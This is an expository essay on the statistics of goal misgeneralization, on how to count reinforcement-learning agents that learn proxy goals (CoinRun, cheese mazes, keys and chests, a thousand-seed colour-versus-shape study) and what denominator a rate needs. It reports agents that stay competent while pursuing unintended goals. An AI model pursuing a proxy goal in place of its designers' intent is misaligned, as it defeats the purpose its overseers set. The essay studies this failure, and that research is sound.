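# The denominator problem in counting intended and proxy goals among trained agents

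## What a rate of proxy goals has to specify

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Most of the research concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in an environment and a training algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. Researchers have demonstrated the failure in video games, simulated worlds and language models, but how often it happens is much less clear. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) at Google DeepMind announced their own examples in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* and said they would be happy to see follow-up work on how likely the failure is in practice.

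A rate of proxy goals is the number of agents that ended up with the wrong goal divided by the number in some larger group of agents. Most of the difficulty is in specifying that larger group. People who track AI accidents have a similar difficulty, which Santoro (2026) named in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*.

A *trained agent* here is a model or policy (a rule for picking the next action) that is produced by a training run and acts in an environment. The *intended goal* is what the designers wanted the agent to pursue, including in situations that training did not cover. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that earned high reward in training because it coincided with the intended goal there.

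The usual illustration is an agent that Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained to collect a coin in a video game (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran capably to the end of the level.

Here, "goal" describes an agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view the agent as performing that task well. They don't require the agent to represent the goal internally or desire it, and they note that several goals may fit the same behaviour.

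### Goals that coincide in training

In the coin game's training levels, a policy that heads for the coin and a policy that heads for the right-hand end make the same moves and collect the same reward. Reward therefore gives the training algorithm no basis for selecting one over the other. More training on the same levels does not change this, and a perfect score does not show which policy the agent has learned.

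*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines when a level distinguishes a proxy goal from the intended goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal there for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Such a level never provides a training signal against pursuing the proxy. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal there for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount.

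A few distinguishing levels in the training set may not be enough to rule out the proxy. Suppose rewards are scaled so that the return from any level lies between 0 and 1, and let α be the fraction of training levels that are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops short of the best possible score by some small gap ε. If α is no larger than ε, the proxy policy counts as a success. For example, if one level in a thousand is distinguishing and the gap is one hundredth, the proxy policy's average loss is at most a tenth of the gap.

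This theorem proves that a nearly optimal policy with the wrong goal exists, but not how often training produces one. According to Shah and colleagues, which of two equally successful models training produces depends on inductive bias, meaning the tendency of a network and its training algorithm towards some solutions over others, and on random effects such as the network's starting weights. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) had already shown a similar effect in predictors for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. Models that did equally well on ordinary tests performed differently on stress tests, even when they differed only in an arbitrary choice such as the random seed.

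So the frequency has to come from observation outside the training conditions. An *off-distribution probe* is a test in conditions unlike training, chosen so that the intended and proxy goals lead to different behaviour. Moving the coin is one example. Repainting the scenery while leaving the coin at the right-hand end doesn't qualify, however strange the scenery looks, because both goals still lead the agent to the same place.

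### Four goal statuses

A count needs a label for every agent in it. That label is the agent's *goal status*, and it can take four values:

- Intended: in the probe, the agent competently does what its designers wanted.
- Proxy: the agent competently pursues a proxy goal in a situation where that goal parts from the intended one. This is goal misgeneralization.
- No readable goal: the agent no longer acts competently, so an observer cannot read any goal from its behaviour. This is a *capability failure*. When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view of its world upside down, it simply got stuck near the top of the map.
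- Unknown: nobody has run an off-distribution probe. Such an agent is an *unprobed agent*.

The line between "proxy" and "no readable goal" is less firm than the list suggests. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's behavior: that it was seeking some reward, or that it was following an unoptimized rule. If the first fits better and the agent still earns little reward, they call it goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. An agent that chases a proxy but could not have achieved the intended goal is therefore a proxy agent under the first definition and a capability failure under the second. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded how often it reached one, the other,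 or neither within 200 steps. An agent that reaches neither in a third of its mazes also has no obvious label until someone sets a cut-off.

"Unknown" is the status people are most likely to get wrong, because an unprobed agent usually has an excellent training record and so seems to belong under "intended". But an agent with a proxy goal would have the same record, which is what makes the goal a proxy. Classifying an agent as "intended" requires a finding from a probe, and its status is "unknown" until there is one. *Accounting for misclassification bias of binary outcomes due to underscreening* describes a similar mistake in medicine, where studies usually class unscreened people as free of a disease and so underestimate how common it is. Most unprobed agents may well have the intended goal, but their training scores are not evidence for it.

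Probing does not remove all doubt either. *Probe sensitivity* is the chance that a probe flags an agent that has a proxy goal. If a probe's sensitivity is 60%, it misses 40 out of 100 competent agents with proxy goals, and the researcher will probably count those 40 as having intended goals.

### Three choices behind the denominator

The *base rate* of proxy goals is the share of a defined population of trained agents whose goal status is "proxy":

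base rate = agents in the population with a proxy goal ÷ all agents in the population

Somebody has to decide which agents belong to the population, what counts as one, and what to do with the agents nobody has probed.

A rate of proxy goals has to specify which agents it covers. A researcher who has trained 100 agents might be describing those 100, every agent that the same procedure would produce, or all agents of that general type. NIST, the US government's standards institute, makes a related distinction in its guidance on AI evaluation between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy across the broader set of similar questions. It warns that the two may differ and need different calculations.

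Generalizing from the agents studied to a larger family takes more than a large sample. A *training seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, and changing only the seed gives another agent from the same procedure. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, points out that the family of models an architecture can yield includes variation in every setting, such as the learning rate, and that varying only the seed samples "a small biased slice" of that family. A hundred seeds can therefore give a good estimate for one procedure but almost no information about a slightly different one.

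A rate also has to specify whether its denominator includes agents that fail because they lack capability. Suppose 100 agents are probed, and 90 pursue a proxy while the other 10 run into walls without showing any identifiable goal. The proxy share is 90% of all probed agents, but 100% of the agents with an identifiable goal. Both figures are defensible, so the reader needs to know which one is reported.

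The *unit of counting* is whatever adds one to the denominator. The seed is an obvious candidate, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that changing the seed alone can change which goal an agent pursues. Other candidates are the environment, the paper, the deployed product, the *training pipeline* (the full sequence of training stages an agent goes through) and the *checkpoint* (a copy of an agent saved at one moment of its training). One training run can produce dozens of checkpoints.

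The remaining question is how to count the unprobed agents. Suppose researchers have probed 20 of 100 agents and found proxy goals in 10 of those 20, and that the probes make no errors.

- Leave the 80 unprobed agents out, and the rate is 10/20, or 50%.
- Enter them as intended, and it is 10/100, or 10%.
- Enter them as unknown, and it lies somewhere between 10/100 and 90/100.

The range in the third entry is 80 percentage points wide, which is exactly the share of agents that nobody probed. Similarly, Manski and Molinari (2020) show in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* that, with no information about untested people, the range for the infection rate is at least as wide as the untested share of the population. In Illinois in early April 2020, about 0.5% of people had been tested, so the range covered almost every value from 0% to 100%.

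Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the agents outside the sample. Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which was reasonable when doctors mostly tested those with symptoms. The same assumption applied to the 100 agents would cap the rate of proxy goals among the unprobed agents at 50%, putting the overall rate between 10% and 50%. The assumption is plausible if researchers chose to probe the suspicious agents, but it has no support if they chose agents that were small and cheap to run.

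### Three invented papers

The choice of unit can change the rate a lot, even when every agent has been probed and nobody disputes the labels. In a hypothetical set of three papers, Paper A has one environment and 100 seeds, and 90 of its agents have a proxy goal. Paper B has three environments with 5 seeds each, and 3 of its 15 agents have a proxy goal, all in the same environment. Paper C has one environment and one seed, and its agent has the intended goal.

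| What adds one to the denominator | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C | Proxy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A seed | 90 of 100 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 1 | 93/116 = 80% |
| An environment, labelled by the majority of its seeds | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 2/5 = 40% |
| A paper, labelled "proxy" if it reports any proxy agent | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2/3 = 67% |
| A seed in Papers A and B, a checkpoint in Paper C | 90 of 100 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 50 | 93/165 = 56% |

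All of these figures are correct, but each is the answer to a different question. Mistakes begin when someone uses one to answer the wrong question.

Predicting what a procedure will produce if rerun requires a count by seed, preferably a separate one for each procedure. Paper A's procedure yields a proxy agent about 90% of the time. The pooled rate of 80% describes a run drawn at random from all 116, and it mostly reflects Paper A, which contributed 100 of them. It would mislead anyone rerunning Paper B, where the observed share is 3 in 5 in one environment and zero in the other two.

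The environment is the sensible unit for counting how many kinds of task yield proxies. Most agents have proxy goals in 2 of the 5 environments, or 40%. If one of Paper B's three proxy agents had turned out differently, that environment would have lost its majority and the share would have dropped to 20%, while the count by seed would have moved from 80% to 79%. Averaging the proxy shares of the five environments (90%, 60% and three zeros) gives 30% and avoids the sudden change at the majority threshold.

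Medical statisticians face the same decision in trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, explain that giving each patient equal weight estimates a different quantity from giving each hospital equal weight, and that the two can differ when results vary with hospital size. In the invented papers, the environment with by far the most seeds also has the highest proxy share, so counting by seed gives the larger number. The difference is not always small. When Kahan and colleagues reanalysed a published trial, the estimated odds ratio ranged from 1.38 (not statistically significant) to 1.83 (statistically significant), depending on how they defined the effect.

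The count by paper describes the literature, and it depends heavily on how thoroughly each team searched for proxy goals. If every agent had a 5% chance of having a proxy goal, a paper with one seed would have a 5% chance of reporting a proxy agent, while a paper with 100 independent seeds would have a greater than 99% chance of reporting at least one.

The share of agents in use that have proxy goals depends on which agents people run, so it can't be determined from any of the rows alone. If people run all 116 final agents equally often, the share is 80%. If they also run every saved copy of Paper C's agent, it is 56%. If they run only Paper C's agent, it is zero.

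The 56% is therefore a sound measure of files in use but a poor measure of what training produces, because Paper C's procedure has still been tried only once. In their statistics for *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) follow the sounder practice of treating the training run from one seed as the unit of replication and its checkpoints as "repeated measurements of that run". Statisticians call it pseudoreplication when such repeated measurements are counted as independent replicates, and it is common in other fields. In *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) surveyed animal experiments in which researchers treated the parents and measured the offspring. Of these, 46% counted non-independent observations as independent, and only 22% replicated the right unit.

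## Agents trained in game levels built to contain a proxy

Researchers first demonstrated goal misgeneralization in trained agents using video games. Langosco and colleagues, who trained the agent that ran past the coin, used Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games in which a program generates every level. They altered the games so that a simple proxy, such as a direction or a corner, coincided with the source of the reward throughout training. Then they tested the agents in levels where the two no longer coincided.

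The agents learned from screen pixels using proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Unless an experiment required otherwise, each agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The levels varied a lot in layout and difficulty, so an agent could not succeed by memorizing a few routes.

### The four games

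| Game | Source of reward | True throughout training | Changed at test | Typical behaviour at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin | The coin is at the right-hand end | The coin is in a random accessible place | Runs to the right-hand end |
| Maze I | Reaching the cheese | The cheese is in the upper right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Goes to the upper right corner |
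| Maze II | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | The target is both yellow and a line | The maze holds a yellow gem and a red line | Goes to the yellow gem |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, which costs one key each | Chests outnumber keys two to one | Keys outnumber chests two to one | Collects every key before opening the last chest |

Only the first two games separate the goals cleanly. In Maze II, the training target was a yellow line, and the reward did not indicate whether color or shape mattered. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the agent's preference for the yellow gem goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant it to collect lines. If they meant it to collect yellow things, the agent has the intended goal. Unless someone states the intended goal before the test, the agent could be counted as having either the intended goal or a proxy.

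In Keys and Chests, keys were scarce during training, so picking up every key helped the agent open chests. At test, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. It also opened chests and earned reward along the way, so whether it gets the "proxy" label depends on how large a detour an observer will overlook. Langosco and colleagues report that the agent "routinely" made such detours but don't give a count.

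### Counting episodes and counting agents

They do give exact counts for two other behaviours. In Maze II, the agent went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 episodes, or single attempts at a level. In a variation on CoinRun, the agent went through the end wall in all 114 episodes. Both figures count episodes rather than agents.

Langosco and colleagues ran the wall experiment to find out which proxy the CoinRun agent had learned. In training, the coin always lay next to a wall, so "go to the wall" would have earned as much reward as "go right". When they made the wall permeable, the agent kept going right every time. The critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall. In a sample of 950 images, the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. Two parts of the same trained system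 therefore had different proxies, and someone who inspected only the critic would have described the agent's goal wrongly.

Both counts also exclude some episodes. The 102 leave out mazes in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, and the 114 include only episodes in which the agent reached the wall. These exclusions make sense, because an episode that ends before the wall cannot show what the agent does there, but they change what the percentage means. If the agent had needed 200 attempts to reach the wall 114 times, it would have run through the wall in 57% of all attempts but 100% of the attempts counted.

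The larger problem is that a hundred episodes from one agent provide very little information about what training produces, however precisely they measure that agent's behavior. Suppose the 102 episodes in Maze II came from a single agent, as the wording suggests. If the episodes are treated as independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for that agent's rate of choosing the gem is about 82% to 94%. But the sample contains only one agent, a proxy agent, so the 95% interval for the underlying share of proxy agents runs from 2.5% to 100%.

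The number of agents is uncertain. In the version published at a conference in 2022, Langosco and colleagues write that the behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds. A later version changes this to "multiple random seeds", and its appendix lists the network and the training settings but not the number of seeds. If the 2022 sentence means ten seeds for each game, the four games contributed 40 agents and used about 1,200 hours of computing.

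"Consistent" also leaves the count unclear. If it means that all ten agents in a game pursued the proxy, the underlying share of agents that do so in that game lies between 69% and 100%. If nine of ten did, the range is about 55% to nearly 100%. Testing each agent for another thousand episodes would barely change either range, because the uncertainty comes from having only ten agents.

### Competence as a condition of entry

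An agent can miss the coin without having a proxy goal. In slides on the same work, Langosco and colleagues give an example of a capability failure, in which they changed the contrast of the CoinRun agent's input image.

To separate such failures from goal misgeneralization, their formal definition puts numbers on the two explanations mentioned earlier: that the policy is an "agent" seeking some reward, or a "device" following an unoptimized rule. Writing τ for a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in an episode), R for a candidate reward and d for a candidate rule, the two explanations assign it these probabilities:

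p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × prior(d)

Each sum runs over every candidate on its side, weighted by how plausible the candidate was beforehand. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. The same calculation also ranks the rewards that the policy might be pursuing.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on paths they built in a 20 by 20 grid. One set of paths led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be. The negative log probability of these paths was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation. Lower is better, so the agent explanation fit much better, and the probability that the paths were goal-directed was 0.9999. Another set imitated a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random everywhere else. For this set, the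 negative log probability was 72 under the agent explanation and 69 under the device explanation, and the probability of goal-directedness fell to about 0.07. Paths that led to the goal's true location also counted as goal-directed, but they failed the other half of the definition because their reward was high.

The definition removes incapable agents from the numerator, but not necessarily from the denominator. If 60 of 100 agents pursue the proxy, 20 pursue the intended goal and 20 do nothing coherent, the proxy share is 60% of all agents, but 75% (60/80) of those with an identifiable goal.

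The gap between the two figures matters most when someone compares training procedures. Suppose a better algorithm makes the 20 incapable agents competent and leaves the other 80 as they were. If all 20 pursue the proxy, the share of all agents that pursue it rises from 60% to 80%. If all 20 pursue the intended goal, that share stays at 60%, but the share among competent agents falls from 75% to 60%. Because only one of the measures shows an improvement in the second case, a paper that reports just one of them should also report how many agents failed.

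Nobody runs the formal test on a game like CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible priors over goals are hard to choose and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. For the games, they used simpler rules based on where the agent ended up.

### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin from 0% to 20%. They counted an agent as incapable in an episode if it died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level, and as misgeneralizing if it missed the coin and reached the end. They measured the first outcome on training levels and the second on test levels. The two frequencies have different denominators, so adding them does not give a total failure rate.

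In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels (2,000 of the usual 100,000) greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and more randomization reduced it further. The game, network and reward were the same with and without randomization. An experimenter could therefore get a high or low rate of proxy goals from CoinRun by choosing whether to randomize the coin's position in those 2,000 levels.

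An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, since the coin may lie on its route. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated, as a baseline, how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline predicts. The coin apparently had some influence on their path, so "move right" describes their behaviour well but not completely.

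The baseline also helps judge how well a probe works. Suppose an agent blind to the coin would touch it by accident in 40% of levels. A test on a single level would then have a sensitivity of 60%, because the agent would pass the other 40% of the time. Across five independent levels, the chance of touching the coin every time is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. A rule that flags any agent with at least one miss would catch about 99% of coin-blind agents, but it would also flag a good agent that missed the coin once.

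Adding variety to the training levels changed agents' behavior more slowly in Maze I. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner, instead of mixing in a few fully random levels, and trained agents with regions of different sizes. The agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer reliably there. How much variety a training set needs seems to depend on where the rewarded object can appear as well as on how many levels vary its position.

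### Two theorems about the training mix

Abdel Sadek and colleagues quantified the training mix as α, the share of distinguishing levels. Their Theorem 1, described earlier, shows that some policy with the proxy goal can pass training if α is no larger than ε, the shortfall allowed in training.

The theorem also gives a lower bound on the proxy policy's loss in deployment. Let β be the fraction of distinguishing levels in deployment, and let C be the loss above which a level counts as distinguishing. The proxy policy loses more than C on each of those levels, so its average loss in deployment is more than βC. For example, take α = 0.001, β = 1 and C = 0.5, with returns scaled from 0 to 1. On average, the policy loses at most 0.001 per level in training, which hardly anyone would notice, and more than 0.5 per level in deployment.

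By the same arithmetic, a proxy policy that loses more than C on every distinguishing level has an average training loss of more than αC, so it cannot pass once αC reaches ε. With ε = 0.01 and C = 0.5, such a policy can always pass when α is 1% or less and can never pass when α is 2% or more. Between those values, the result depends on the game. A policy that pursues the proxy in only some distinguishing levels loses less and could still pass at a higher α.

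Theorem 2 concerns a different training objective, minimax expected regret. A policy's regret on a level is the highest return any policy could earn there minus the policy's own return. Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax training minimizes the policy's average regret on the mix where that regret is highest, as if an adversary had chosen the mix.

In the proof, the policy can see which level it is in, so one policy could in principle play every level perfectly, with zero regret. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy that comes within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the deployment mix. If ε is no larger than βC, the policy cannot be one of the proxy policies from Theorem 1, whose regret in deployment exceeds βC.

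α no longer appears because the adversary can fill the training set with distinguishing levels, however rare they were to begin with. This requires that such levels be available for training and that the reward in them be correct, both of which Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume. It also requires an adversary that can find these levels, and real algorithms only approximate such an adversary.

### Three mazes and several training methods

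Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three small grid mazes modelled on the Procgen games. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually shares a square with a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. Keys and Chests has 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels. They varied α from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0% and 100% as baselines. At each setting, they trained agents with 8 seeds in Cheese in the Corner, 3 in Cheese on a Dish and 5 in Keys and Chests.

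The standard method was domain randomization, which draws training levels from a fixed mix. The two alternatives approximate the adversary by storing levels with high estimated regret and training on them repeatedly. Robust prioritized level replay can store only levels it has already drawn from the mix, while ACCEL also edits stored levels to make similar ones. Both alternatives need an estimate of the best possible return in a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a practical estimate, the highest score achieved so far on the level, and an exact value computed by a program that solves the maze.

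With domain randomization, agents in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% or more of training. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. The adversarial methods generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. All of them succeeded in Cheese in the Corner at 1%, and ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three mazes at every positive α tested.

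| Training method | Distinguishing levels in training | Environments in which agents pursued the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.1% | 3 of 3 |
| Domain randomization | 1% | 2 of 3 |
| Domain randomization | About 10% | 0 of 3 |
| ACCEL with exact regret | 0.1% | 0 of 3 |

The rate by environment ranges from 100% to zero for the same list of environments. The top and bottom rows, which show these two extremes, also have the same underlying mix of levels.

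ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in one case, Keys and Chests with the practical estimate of regret. Distinguishing levels there have few chests, so an agent is unlikely to reach a high score by chance, and the method underestimates how much better the agent could have done. Theorem 2 still holds, but in this case the algorithm was not close to the adversary that the theorem assumes.

Other choices, which a reader might take for technical details, also affected the results:

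- Length of training: in Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, domain randomization gradually stopped producing proxy behaviour when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. That would turn the first row of the table into 2 of 3 if the other mazes stayed as they were. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps did not help much.
- The agent's view of the maze: the main experiment represents the cheese once in the agent's input and the dish six times. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this to encourage the agent to follow the dish, "eliciting a clearer case of goal misgeneralization". When they represented the dish only once, every method was fairly robust, even at small α.
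- Edits to levels: when they allowed ACCEL's edits to separate the cheese from the corner, it prevented goal misgeneralization even with no distinguishing levels in the original mix.

The second of these is the clearest case of experimenters setting the rate. This is legitimate, since a researcher testing a remedy for proxy goals needs a reliable supply of agents that learn them. But the frequency of dish-seeking agents then partly reflects how many times the dish appears in the input.

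A further experiment shows why any comparison of methods needs the competence condition. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that picks levels with low return instead of high regret. The easiest levels of this kind to find are ones nobody can solve, and in Cheese in the Corner, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the stored levels. The resulting agents performed poorly in every kind of level. If 100 agents all fail like this, the proxy share of all agents is 0%, which looks like a complete success. The share among competent agents is more informative because it is 0/0, which is undefined and shows that there were no competent agents to count.

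The published results for these mazes are average returns, which aren't enough on their own to count the agents that learned each goal. Suppose an agent that always finds the cheese scores 0.8 and one that never does scores 0. An average of 0.4 over eight seeds could come from four agents of each kind, or from eight agents that each find the cheese half the time. The proxy share would be 50% in the first case and either 0% or 100% in the second, depending on the cut-off for calling an agent's goal intended.

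Such mixed agents do occur. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one trained agent from each setting in Cheese in the Corner and tested it in 122 levels with the same walls but different cheese positions. As α rose or the method improved, the agents found the cheese in a larger share of positions, though some blind spots remained. An agent that succeeds in 80 of the 122 positions (66%) would count as having the intended goal if the cut-off were half, but not if it were 90%.

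Low returns can also come from incompetence, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked for this. The agents did well on ordinary levels, except for Keys and Chests agents that had never trained on them. When returns for the intended goal fell in distinguishing levels, returns for the proxy goal rose. In Cheese in the Corner, walls block the way to the cheese in about 7% of test levels, so a small part of the shortfall would occur even in an agent with exactly the intended goal.

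### Environments as the unit of counting

The four Procgen games are a poor basis for estimating the fraction of environments in which training yields a proxy goal. Training yielded one in all four, but these games are in the sample because someone expected them to produce proxies. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had proposed a maze with a fixed goal location as a possible way to induce goal misgeneralization, and Matthew Barnett had proposed making keys scarce and then plentiful. Langosco and colleagues built both. Environments that yielded nothing interesting may also be less likely to be published.

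Counting by environment requires a rule for sampling from a larger collection that includes games in which nobody has noticed a proxy. Suppose a list contains 100 environments that people wrote for other purposes. In 30 of them, some simple proxy coincides with the intended goal throughout training, and in 24 of those 30, most agents learn the proxy. The rate is 24% for the whole list (24/100) and 80% for environments that contain a proxy (24/30). Experiments on games built to contain a proxy can estimate only the 80%. To get the 24%, someone would also have to check how many environments on the list contain a proxy.

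Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization requires training diverse enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that tracks the intended goal in training but separates from it later. They consider both conditions easy to meet, since almost every real problem calls for diverse training and complex environments are full of proxies. Their argument is a reason to expect the availability figure to be well above zero in realistic tasks, but it is not a measurement of that figure. They add that meeting both conditions does not guarantee that an agent will learn the proxy.

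Besides listing the games, the rule has to specify the training mix, because each game is a family of environments with adjustable settings. A seemingly neutral choice of mixes can decide the answer. Suppose that in Cheese in the Corner, domain randomization yields proxy agents whenever α is below 10% and never otherwise. Someone who spaces values of α evenly on a logarithmic scale, trying each power of ten from 0.001% to 10%, will find proxies in 4 settings out of 5, or 80%. Someone who spaces them evenly on a linear scale, trying every whole percentage from 1% to 100%, will find proxies in 9 out of 100, or 9%.

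A defensible rule would tie these settings to something outside the experiment. For instance, a researcher could draw tasks at random from those that developers train agents on, and keep each developer's levels, method and length of training. The rate would apply to that population of tasks at that time. It would probably need revising whenever developers changed their methods, since a switch from domain randomization to a good adversarial method could lower the rate even if the tasks stayed the same.

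### What an existence proof establishes

Defenders of this research could reply, largely correctly, that nobody presented these experiments as measurements of rates. Langosco and colleagues write that for their purposes "it is enough to show that a plausible proxy objective exists". They come closest to a claim about frequency in the conference version, where they list among their contributions a demonstration that goal misgeneralization "can be a significant issue" even when capability failures are rare. In the later version, they write instead that they showcase the phenomenon. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise present Theorem 1 as a statement about possibility.

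One well-documented case can refute a general claim without a denominator. CoinRun is a counterexample to the claim that a correct reward function and enough varied training reliably produce an agent with the intended goal. The reward was correct and the agent had 100,000 varied levels to learn from, but it became good at the game while learning to go to the wrong place.

The experiments also support causal conclusions that do not depend on how researchers chose the games. When researchers change only the fraction of distinguishing levels and the agents' behaviour changes with it, the fraction is the likely cause. The same holds for the number of times the dish appears in the input. Developers could therefore look for training situations in which the intended goal and its likely proxies lead to different behaviour, and add more of them. Researchers would need to test separately how much this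 helps in systems much larger than maze-solving agents.

Experiments of this kind could at most supply a rate for one fixed procedure, with the game, training mix, method and length of training all specified, so "89%" should not be read as the chance that a trained agent has a proxy goal. Even a rate for one procedure would be rough with so few seeds. If all three agents at some setting of Cheese on a Dish pursued the dish, the underlying share could be anywhere from 29% to 100%. Eight out of eight in Cheese in the Corner would raise the lower end to 63%. Narrowing the range requires training many more agents with the same procedure, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek later did for the maze with the yellow gem and the red line.

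## A thousand maze agents that differ only in their random seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained just over 1,000 agents, in six batches, to find a coloured line in a maze. Within a batch, the agents differed only in their random seed. They started from the code that Langosco and colleagues had used for the maze with the yellow gem and the red line. At first they got the same result, with agents from several seeds going to the gem.

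Ramanauskas and Şimşek then noticed a flaw in the test. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent receives a copy shrunk to 64 by 64. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the gem only about a fifth of the time but erased the line about half the time, leaving the agent no line to go for in those levels.

A rough calculation, assuming the two objects disappear independently, shows how much this could matter. An agent that prefers lines might always choose the line when it is visible, go to the gem when only the gem is visible, and reach either one equally often when both are missing. It would end up at the gem in 45% of mazes, and an agent with no preference would end up there in 65%. Langosco and colleagues measured 89%, which is higher than both, so the preference for the gem is probably real, but the missing lines make that figure weaker evidence than it seems.

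### A maze that takes forty minutes to learn

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version to remove the flaw. Every maze is 5 by 5 squares and has no dead ends, so an agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. The line and the gem come in matching pure colours, and both stay visible after shrinking. In the test, touching either object ends the episode. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 40 hours for the original maze.

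In most experiments they trained 100 agents, changing only the seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Each agent trained for 10 million steps and then played the same 1,000 levels, none of which were used in training.

They recorded two numbers for each agent. One is its preference, the share of levels in which it reached a given object first. A competent agent sometimes steps on one object on its way to the other, so even an agent that always pursues the same object won't score 100%. To measure how often this happens, they tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time. They therefore took 80% as the baseline for a full preference.

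The other number is the average episode length, which measures competence. A trained agent takes about 4 steps to reach an object, and an agent moving at random takes about 96. The average can be misleading, because an agent that succeeds quickly in most levels but gets stuck in the rest could average 200 steps with a median of 4. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this.

With 1,000 levels, the margin of error on one agent's preference is at most about 3 percentage points. If one agent picks the gem 80% of the time and another picks it 50% of the time, the difference is too large to be sampling error.

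### Three tests of the same agents

The first batch of 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour.

| Choice in the test | What the 100 agents did |
|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Most strongly preferred the gem, but several competent agents had no preference |
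| Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line and others preferred the gem, mostly without losing competence |
| Blue line or yellow gem | They preferred the gem, and some lost competence |

If the designers wanted the agents to reach lines, most of this batch would count as "proxy" in the test with the red line, but many of the same agents would count as "intended" in the test with the green line. The agents and their training are the same in both tests, so anyone reporting a base rate has to specify the test as well as the training procedure.

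The agents that chose the green line may not have learned to look for lines. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so the yellow line shows up in both the red and green grids, and an agent can find it using either. An agent that relies on the red grid can't detect a green line, so it goes to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that preferred the green line relied on the green grid. They attribute the different result with the red line to the background textures, which contain more of some colours than others.

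To test this explanation, they trained 100 new agents with plain black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines now looked much more alike. When the agents chose between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference. The two lines have the same shape, so shape could not have determined the agents' preferences.

If this explanation is right, an agent that relies on the green grid should prefer both a green line and a yellow gem to a red line, because red lines don't show up in that grid. Across the 100 agents, the preference for green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference for yellow gems (R² = 0.56).

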